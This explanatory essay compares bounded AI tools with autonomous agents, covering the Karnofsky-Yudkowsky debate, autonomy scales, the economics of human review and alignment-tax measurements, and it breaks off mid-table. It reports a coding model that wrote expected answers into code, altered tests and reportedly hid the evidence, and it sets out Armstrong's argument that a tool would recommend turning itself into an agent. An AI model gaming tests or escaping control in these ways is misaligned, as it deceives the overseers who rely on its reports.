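# Can bounded AI tools compete with autonomous agents?

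## What separates a tool from an agent?

In AI safety research, a tool is an AI system that returns information or a proposal and leaves the action to someone else. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no approval along the way. A route planner that shows a driver the way to the airport is a tool, and a self-driving taxi is an agent. Many systems fall between the two and differ in autonomy, which is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. A system is bounded if someone has limited its tasks, permissions, running time or actions in advance, and a tool is the strictest kind of bounded system.

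The distinction matters because many of the field's worst scenarios involve an AI that pursues a goal its makers never intended and resists anyone who tries to stop it. If the AI only answers questions, much of that worry seems to go away. But then somebody else has to do the work, and a company or an army that lets its AI do it may get more done.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky put the distinction between tools and agents at the centre of a debate in 2012. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on how to give a superhumanly intelligent AI safe goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because it seemed to assume that such an AI would be an agent.

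Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He described both tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool tells the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also scored well. Programmers can replace one second step with the other wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the television quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

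A tool differs from the older idea of an "oracle AI", which Karnofsky took to be a system with its own goals that people confine and question. A tool has no goals of its own. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data, D, as fixed and recommend that people collect more. The second was that an AI that improves its own code might turn into an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. The third was that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching agents.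 That is a fair point against the institute, but it doesn't refute the prediction that people might build agents anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. He thought the word "tool" hid most of the difficulty. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no machine could check every possible plan for curing a disease. A planner has to use shortcuts to search, so its plan depends on those shortcuts as well as on the question. Summarizing the plan in a way people can understand is also hard. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence.

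Yudkowsky used an example borrowed from a reader to argue that an AI instructed to make its reports accurate and easy to follow could still cause harm. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that he will die soon whatever he does, and in despair he kills himself. The report has come true, the disease is gone, and the cure cost nothing. Nobody gave the AI any power to act, but it caused his death by choosing its words for their results.

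Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. Most software acts without human confirmation, because a person's input would take too much time or effort, or add too little. For example, computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

The force of the patient example depends on how developers build the system. Karnofsky was picturing a program that scores routes and prints the winner in a fixed format, without taking the reader's reaction into account. Modern chatbots are different because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards a model for its effect on the rater. Karnofsky also came to rely less on the distinction between tools and agents.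 He had once guessed that it explained why so few AI experts worried about the danger, but in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that after getting to know the field, he no longer believed experts had strong reasons for their calm.

### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

People who call an AI system non-agentic may mean that nobody trained the model to bring about outcomes, that the system takes no actions, or that a person approves every action it takes. These properties are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in how much they disadvantage a system.

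The newest and least intuitive meaning concerns training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves to win. A program that only estimates how likely a photo is to show a cat isn't goal-directed, though it would become so if its makers deliberately gave cats double weight in training. The group's proposed "Scientist AI" is also a predictor without goals, and its training would never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

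Bengio and colleagues compare a system that takes no actions to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A chatbot with no access to files, websites or accounts comes close to this, even if its developer trained it heavily on outcomes. Such a system can still have large effects. The essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google Maps reshapes traffic across whole cities because many drivers follow its recommendations.

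Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies a stricter standard for tools, under which people both approve every action and carry it out.

A system can be non-agentic in one of these ways and fully agentic in another. Bengio and colleagues say that their own predictor could become part of an agent if someone asked it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carried out the answer, fed back what happened and asked again. The predictor itself would still have no goals. Readers raised a similar worry about Karnofsky's tool in a discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, where one remarked that anyone with the technology for a general-purpose tool would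 also have the technology for a general-purpose agent.

Consider one job. An online shop charges sales tax twice on some orders, and a programmer wants the bug gone.

With a pure predictor, the programmer lists possible causes and repairs, or leaves that to a scaffold, the ordinary code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. The predictor returns a probability for each, such as 85% that the tax function runs once in the basket and again at checkout. It has no preference about which repair the shop adopts. The drawback is mainly for the developer, who cannot reward the model for finished repairs and has to get the same skill some other way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the proposal, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit. But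 settling the matter would take a predictor that matches the best existing models, and the 2025 paper conceded that researchers had tried its methods of inference only on narrow domains with short theories.

With a chatbot that takes no actions, the programmer pastes in the code and the error message, gets back a rewritten function, copies it over, runs the tests and returns with the next error. The chatbot's model can be as good as the one in the best agent, but the programmer still has to spend time on these steps.

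A system that needs the programmer's approval at every step still opens the files, edits them and runs the tests itself. If the repair takes forty steps and the programmer needs thirty seconds to judge each one, approval takes twenty minutes of attention, and the programmer has to stay until the repair is done. The protection is also limited by how well the programmer understands what is on the screen. Another reader in the *Objection 2* thread imagined asking a tool for peace on earth and getting only the reply "press Enter for achieving peace", with nothing but crickets left two years after somebody pressed it.

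An agent can take a bug report in the evening and have a repair ready by morning, but it may have cheated. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. When given code to fix, the model sometimes wrote in the answers that the tests expected, or changed the tests. Some users said that it hid the evidence in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the training, which rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. A programmer who read every edit might have caught this, and a model that had not been rewarded for passing tests would have been less likely to cheat.

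### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, so several researchers have proposed scales for it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels, based on how much of a program's course the model controls and how much its developers fixed beforehand. The kinds of products sold in late 2026 fit these levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Products that fit |
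|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | A chatbot or summariser with no access to other software |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | How each path works | A help desk that sorts messages into refunds and repairs |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What kind of function runs | An assistant that words its own web searches |
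| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | A travel agent that searches, compares and books |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, by default | A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code |

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build the last one. On the four lower levels, they reason, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the model writes and runs its own code, so it can create the function it needs to contact them.

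Coding agents' place on the scale is debatable. They write and run new code, which puts them on the top row, but the paper elsewhere defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sealed test environment with few permissions may not meet that definition. The scale also doesn't account for approval or training. A coding agent that asks before every command would get the same rating as one that never asks, although the programmer with the tax bug would notice the difference.

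### Agents in late 2026

By late 2026 the upper levels are in ordinary commercial use. Agents search the web and compile reports, operate other programs, and write, test and repair software. A good coding agent can complete on its own a job that would take a skilled programmer a full working day. Some agents also do scientific research. Nature published a description of one, The AI Scientist, in March 2026. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the system handles the whole process from idea to written paper, and one of its manuscripts passed peer review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

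Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects people to abandon tools for agents because agents will both act and learn better, so people who use them will outcompete those who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It*, agree that customers and investors want agents, and add that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, whatever its developers intend.

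Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, proposes getting broad capability from many separate, bounded AI services instead of one general agent. Bengio thinks a predictor with no goals could speed up science and monitor other people's agents. In the announcement that sums up this aim as "a scientist, not an agent", LawZero also says it is now researching how to extend the predictor into agentic systems.

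## Why would an agent be worth more than a tool?

Gwern's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that an agent is worth more than a tool because it does the whole job, while a tool leaves the customer with the rest of the work. A driver who asks for directions wants to be at the airport, and would be happy to get there without driving. An investor wants the profit from a trade that makes sense for only a few microseconds, and advice about that trade is worthless by the time anyone has read it.

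Once machines do most of a process, the people who do the rest soon become its slowest part. Gwern imagines a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. However good the program gets, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now while it keeps the supervisor, a limit that a rival without one doesn't face.

The gain from removing the person also grows as the AI improves. If the AI needs a day for its share of the work, a few minutes of human approval hardly matter, but if it needs a second, approval takes up nearly all of the total time. Gwern argues that at some point a firm may do better with an unsupervised AI that is much faster or cheaper, even if it is worse in many other respects. Regulation, odd cases and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to unsupervised AI, but Gwern expects the pressure on firms to continue.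 This argument doesn't depend on Gwern's other claim, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is also a resource, and it may be the most capable one. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan might do this less openly, by copying the software into another design, or by getting people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so reliably, that it is effectively an agent.

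A reader objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would do just that. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The discussion also turned to Google Maps, which directs people to the place they ask for. It searches only through routes, and no route involves rebuilding Google Maps, whereas Armstrong's argument needs a tool that can consider any kind of plan. He accepted that he had shown his argument only for a toy case.

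A tool like that could recommend an agent without any hidden motive, though. If a company asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to process five thousand invoices a month, the honest answer may well be to use an AI agent. The company can refuse, but then it gives up whatever money the agent would have saved.

### Amdahl's law

How much time an agent would save depends on how much of the time people take up. Engineers work this out with Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about the benefits of extra processors. If a step takes up a fraction p of the total time, and someone makes that step s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

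1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a step takes a fraction p of a process's total time, speeding up that step can make the whole process at most 1 / (1 − p) times as fast, even if the step becomes instant. In Gwern's trading example, the program accounts for half the delay, so p is 0.5 and an instant program would only double the firm's speed. Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time makes a process about 11% faster.

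Anthropic has published figures that show how large the human share can be. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own staff, who use its Claude agents for much of their work. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In a ten-minute session, that would mean two minutes of work by the AI and eight minutes of waiting. Here is what happens to such a session as the AI gets faster and the person doesn't:

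| Speed of the AI | AI's working time | Waiting time | Waiting as a share of the session | Gain from removing the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 80% | 5 times faster |
| Twice as fast | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 89% | 9 times faster |
| Ten times as fast | 12 seconds | 8 minutes | 98% | 41 times faster |

A firm that keeps the person and buys an AI ten times as fast cuts the session only from 10 minutes to 8.2. Keeping the old AI and getting staff to answer in half the time would cut it to 6 minutes.

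The fivefold gain is an upper limit, because agents wait for people for reasons other than approval. The employee may be in a meeting or working out what to ask for next. A more autonomous agent can skip the approval, but somebody still has to decide what the company wants. Agents that work in short bursts will also spend a large share of their time waiting. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the typical stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026. If a person takes three minutes to reply after each 45-second stretch, the agent spends 80% of the time waiting.

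An agent that never waits for a person still has other delays. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night when agents built eleven features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. Another agent approved their plans and merged their work, so no person held them up. The model was working for only 26% of the time, and the rest went to builds, tests, checks in a simulated phone and other waiting. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have made that night's work only about 1.35 times faster. These figures come from one developer's log, and the agent that sorted the hours into categories estimated that it might have put about 10% of them in the wrong category. Still, a few changes to the process doubled the number of features in the next run.

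### One person, many agents

A session can wait eight minutes for a person without losing eight minutes of work. Engineers distinguish latency, the time one job takes, from throughput, the number of jobs finished in an hour. Suppose each ten-minute session consists of two minutes of the agent's work, two minutes of a person's attention, and six minutes of waiting while the person deals with other agents. One person can then run five sessions at once and finish thirty an hour. Each agent still spends 80% of its time waiting for the person, but an idle agent costs very little, and the person is never idle.

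For some jobs, latency matters in itself. A late trade is useless, and a shop loses sales every minute its website is down. For most office work, throughput matters more, and we can learn little about it from the 80% figure. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Human attention also limits throughput. If each session needs two minutes of a person's attention, one person can handle at most thirty an hour, however fast the agents run. Beyond that rate, adding agents only lengthens the queue. An agent that needs no human attention escapes this limit, but a bounded system largely escapes it too if its owner inspects only one session in ten, which would raise the ceiling to three hundred an hour.

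Anthropic's staff seem to be close to the limit. Hochstein lists how long people in each department would need to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance, which is more than a normal working week. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. The figures rule out reading everything, but they don't measure how long a sensible check would take, because much of this text probably needs no reader.

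Choosing what to read is also hard. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Managing agents, which includes writing their instructions and monitoring what they do, has become a job of its own that the study calls "meta-work". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%. The 22% comes from software that classified 2,000 one-line chat summaries, as Park (2026) explains in the Korean-language summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, so it doesn't measure the working day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, nonetheless gives it as a share of employees' time.

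The study found that by August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked, and for nineteen in the research organisation. According to Park, the authors assumed a forty-hour week for each employee, added up the hours of agents running side by side, and left out only waits of more than thirty minutes. These ratios also need care, because the agents' total may include many shorter waits and an hour of an agent's time needn't be worth an hour of a person's.

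Engineers were making about five times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes at the company, which had tripled in size within a year, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters wrote much more code afterwards, and the agents' code was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed.

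However, the study acknowledges that the engineers didn't adopt agents at random. Those with the most code to write may have started first. Anthropic also released no raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, objected that the company wanted to sell shares and that no outside auditor had assessed the results (quoted in Bot Mutiny from the Guardian).

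Randomised experiments would settle more, but they have become hard to run. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, tried one with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

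*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence, from outside Anthropic, on whether review holds firms back. It uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of coding agents with late adopters and firms that had none. Agents raised the amount of new code by 30%. The number of software tasks that firms completed rose by too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Much of the gap arose in code review, where a colleague reads a change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

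This partly supports Gwern, since the human step had become the bottleneck. But the reviewers were also finding more to fix. A firm that dropped its reviews would release software sooner, but with the mistakes its reviewers would have caught. We can't tell from Chen and Stratton's figures whether the added speed or the added mistakes would matter more, and agents have improved since March.

### When a check pays for itself

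The choice comes down to a break-even rule. A check pays when the chance that it catches an error, times the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of checking, delay included. In symbols, with c for the chance of catching an error, L for the loss it would cause, K for the cost of the reviewer's time and D for the cost of the delay, a check pays when

c × L > K + D

Some invented numbers for the online shop that charged sales tax twice show when a review is worthwhile. If 5% of an agent's repairs contain a serious mistake and a reviewer spots 60% of those, 3% of reviews catch one. If a review takes $15 of the programmer's time and the delay costs another $5, it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $670. Charging the wrong tax on thousands of orders would easily cost that much, so a tax repair is worth reviewing, but a repair to a crooked button isn't.

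Suppose a better model makes a serious mistake in only 0.5% of repairs. If the reviewer still catches the same share of mistakes, the threshold rises to about $6,700. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger than the delay calculation alone suggests, because a better AI leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to catch and also makes the review slow by comparison.

The reviewer can also get worse. Gwern mentions drivers who follow their GPS so habitually that they lose the ability to correct it. A reviewer may even add errors, which count against review under the rule. Gwern writes that in chess played with computer help, players from around 2007 increasingly lost through human mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. How often reviewers help varies greatly from task to task. Hochstein worries about where future reviewers will come from. Senior engineers start out as junior ones, and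 junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026.

But people give better AI harder jobs, where mistakes are more likely and more serious. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote its staff study, said in January 2026 that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight more valuable for those tasks (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). In July, according to Fortune (2026), McCrory still thought that complex work depended on people to direct the AI and catch its errors. Anthropic's hiring managers seem to agree, since they now put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise.

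By this rule, the human check is worth dropping where actions are frequent, low-stakes and easy to undo, or where software can test the result. Examples include filtering spam, choosing the next video and making small code changes with good automatic tests. It is also worth dropping in high-frequency trading, where the delay alone would ruin the business, even though errors there can be enormous. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Nobody could have approved each order, but a firm can set a loss in advance at which all trading stops. The program is then a bounded system with no human in the loop, and the limit barely slows it.

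Checks are worth keeping where an action is rare, expensive or hard to reverse, such as deleting a customer database, signing a contract or paying a large sum to a new supplier. Many jobs mix such actions with ones that don't need a check. In the forty-step repair of the tax bug, the first thirty-nine steps could happen on a test copy, and only the last would change the live shop. One careful review before that last step would give most of the protection of forty approvals in much less time. This assumes that whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss from a mistake. A firm will check too little if its customers bear that loss instead.

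Amdahl's law can also favour the tool. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is an AI that picks out promising drug molecules for doctors to test on patients. If the trial takes two years, a full day spent reviewing the AI's choice adds about 0.14% to the total time, so an agent that skipped the review would be barely any faster.

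## How is the cost of a safer design measured?

A firm can compare the cost of one review with the cost of the mistake it might prevent, but a developer choosing between a bounded system and an agent has to compare whole designs. Researchers call the extra cost of the safer design its alignment tax or safety tax ("alignment" is the work of getting an AI system to do what people want). Part of that tax is the performance cost, which is how much worse the safer design is in quality, speed or price than the best less safe design. A design is competitive if its disadvantages are small enough that developers and buyers would still choose it.

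### Taxes and competitiveness

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, splits the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much a model's score at some skill falls after alignment. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model, trained only to predict text, into one that is aligned enough to release.

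Leike's figures come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that aligning it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to three by reusing data and code. But he warned that the same methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) compares a design with its rivals instead of with its own unaligned version. A design is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready at about the same time.

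*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses two categories, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A design is training competitive if a team that is ahead could use the safer training process without losing its lead. It is performance competitive if the finished product would fill the economic niches that people want advanced AI to fill. Performance competitiveness matters for tools because a chatbot can answer questions as well as any agent and still be useless to a buyer who wants the work done overnight.

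The lists fit together roughly like this:

| What the safer design may lose | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of its work | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Money to run it | Performance tax, converted into computing | Cost | Performance |
| Money to build it | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Time until it is ready | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training |

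None of the lists has a separate row for the user's time, which is often a tool's largest cost. Leike's definition only compares models, so it leaves out the time a programmer spends copying code to and from a chatbot.

How much a tax matters depends on the competition. In Kokotajlo's most extreme scenario, the first project to reach a certain level of ability gains control of the future, so a rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In a world economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and quality determine which system wins.

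Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the market for language models, where customers can easily switch. But he would accept a far larger tax for AI that does safety research inside a company. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

### Converting lost quality into computing

A buyer can't tell from a lower test score how much money the safer design will cost. Leike therefore asks how much extra computing the safer model needs at run time to raise its score back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

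One way to spend the extra computing is "best-of-n", where the model makes n attempts and something picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, which is a 100% tax. Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and gives the tax as 40%. That counts all four attempts, although the model would have made the first one anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one attempt and ten take four, which makes 130 attempts instead of 100. Under his own definition the tax is 30%. In general, if a share f of tasks needs n attempts, the tax is

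T = f × (n − 1)

Suppose a safer model repairs 60% of bugs at the first try, and its rival repairs 84%. If the safer model's attempts are independent, two attempts both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so best-of-2 matches the rival but doubles the computing, a tax of 100%. The increase is a much smaller share of the whole job if a person reviews the result. If the computing for one repair costs $1 and the review costs $15, the second attempt raises the total from $16 to $17, or about 6%.

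In practice, attempts aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Repetition helps only with that last group, so more attempts couldn't raise the agent's success rate much above two thirds, or close the gap with a rival that solved 80%. Best-of-n also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt, such as a set of tests, and many kinds of office work have none.

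### Converting lost quality into months

We can also express the gap as a delay. If a bounded system can do today what the best agents could do eight months ago, it is eight months behind. To calculate the delay, we need a measure of ability that grows at a fairly steady rate. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

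METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

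where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would need less time.

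On METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. With d for the doubling time, a safer design trails the frontier by

lag = d × log₂(best horizon / safer design's horizon)

A fourfold gap is two doublings, or eight months if the doubling time d is four months. But the answer depends heavily on d. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, the same gap would be just over a year.

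Cotra, who works at METR, also gives figures that show how rough the result can be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve hours. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives a lag of five months for the older model. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lag could be anywhere from ten days to fifteen months, even if the older model's horizon was exactly five hours.

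The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

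Some errors affect the lag less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies both designs' horizons by the same factor also leaves their ratio unchanged.

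A bigger problem is that the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but the formula treats both as a lag of 13 months.

Agents may also do better on these tasks than on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI released on its staff's research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. If messy work shortens both designs' horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. But Naam also finds that horizons are growing much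 more slowly on real work, and with a longer doubling time, the same ratio means a longer lag.

Faster progress shortens a safer design's lag in months, even if the design gets no better relative to its rival. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent rate of improvement at about twice the earlier one, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, a fourfold gap between the two designs would shrink from eight months to four.

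Researchers can't measure a time horizon for a tool that takes no actions, because METR's tasks require a system that can edit files and run programs. They would have to measure a person and the tool together, as they do in trials of supervised work.

### Early measurements

The first results came from language models that only wrote text. InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues that also found losses in reading comprehension. Merging models worked best against these losses but didn't eliminate them.

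However, on prompts from OpenAI's website, people on average preferred the aligned model, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By that standard, the alignment tax was strongly negative, because alignment had made the model easier to use.

However, refusals can make a product less competitive. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and more people adopted them, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

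In 2025 researchers found a new version of the problem in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the experiments in *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, with no tax if the score holds or rises. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce it, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. These studies show how safety training affects a model's reasoning, but they show much less about what an agent loses when its owner limits its actions.

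### What checks cost agents

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits in 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop. In the simplest version, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the strictest, the same model also acted as a checker, comparing each action with company rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. If an action broke a rule, the checker sent it back for revision.

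The checks intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that developers charge for. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the larger model succeeded in 21% of cases on the simpler tasks, and recovery on the harder shop tasks was close to zero. The extra tokens did not restore the lost performance. If they had, they would count as a tax of 100–180% on Leike's scale.

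These numbers are not a reliable guide to the best agents of late 2026, because the two models had roughly 9 and 20 billion parameters and each checked its own work. After three rejected attempts, the system accepted the last one anyway.

The study's scoring method is more useful than its numbers because it separates safe successes from those that break the rules. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them by breaking a rule, and a bounded system completes 30, all properly. An ordinary benchmark would score the bounded system half as high, even though it completed 50% more tasks the way the company wanted, 30 compared with the agent's 20.

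Better design can reduce the loss. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. On another benchmark, for agents that control a body, an agent designed for safety came much closer to completing tasks safely than ordinary agents did.

Checks also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study that replayed recorded agent runs and found that generic safety rules fired on 29.3% of the harmless ones. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them would take an average of about 35 seconds per harmless run. That is much less than two minutes on every run, but still a lot of attention to spend on false alarms.

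The closest figure for human approval is the 80% waiting time at Anthropic, though only part of that time is spent waiting for approval. The cost of automatic review is easier to measure. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compared three ways of matching 452 classical texts with their translations: a single request to a model, an agent, and an agent with an audit of its work. The audit checked quality, not safety, but the cost of a safety audit would be calculated in a similar way.

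| Method | Price relative to a single request | Total task time | Time per text |
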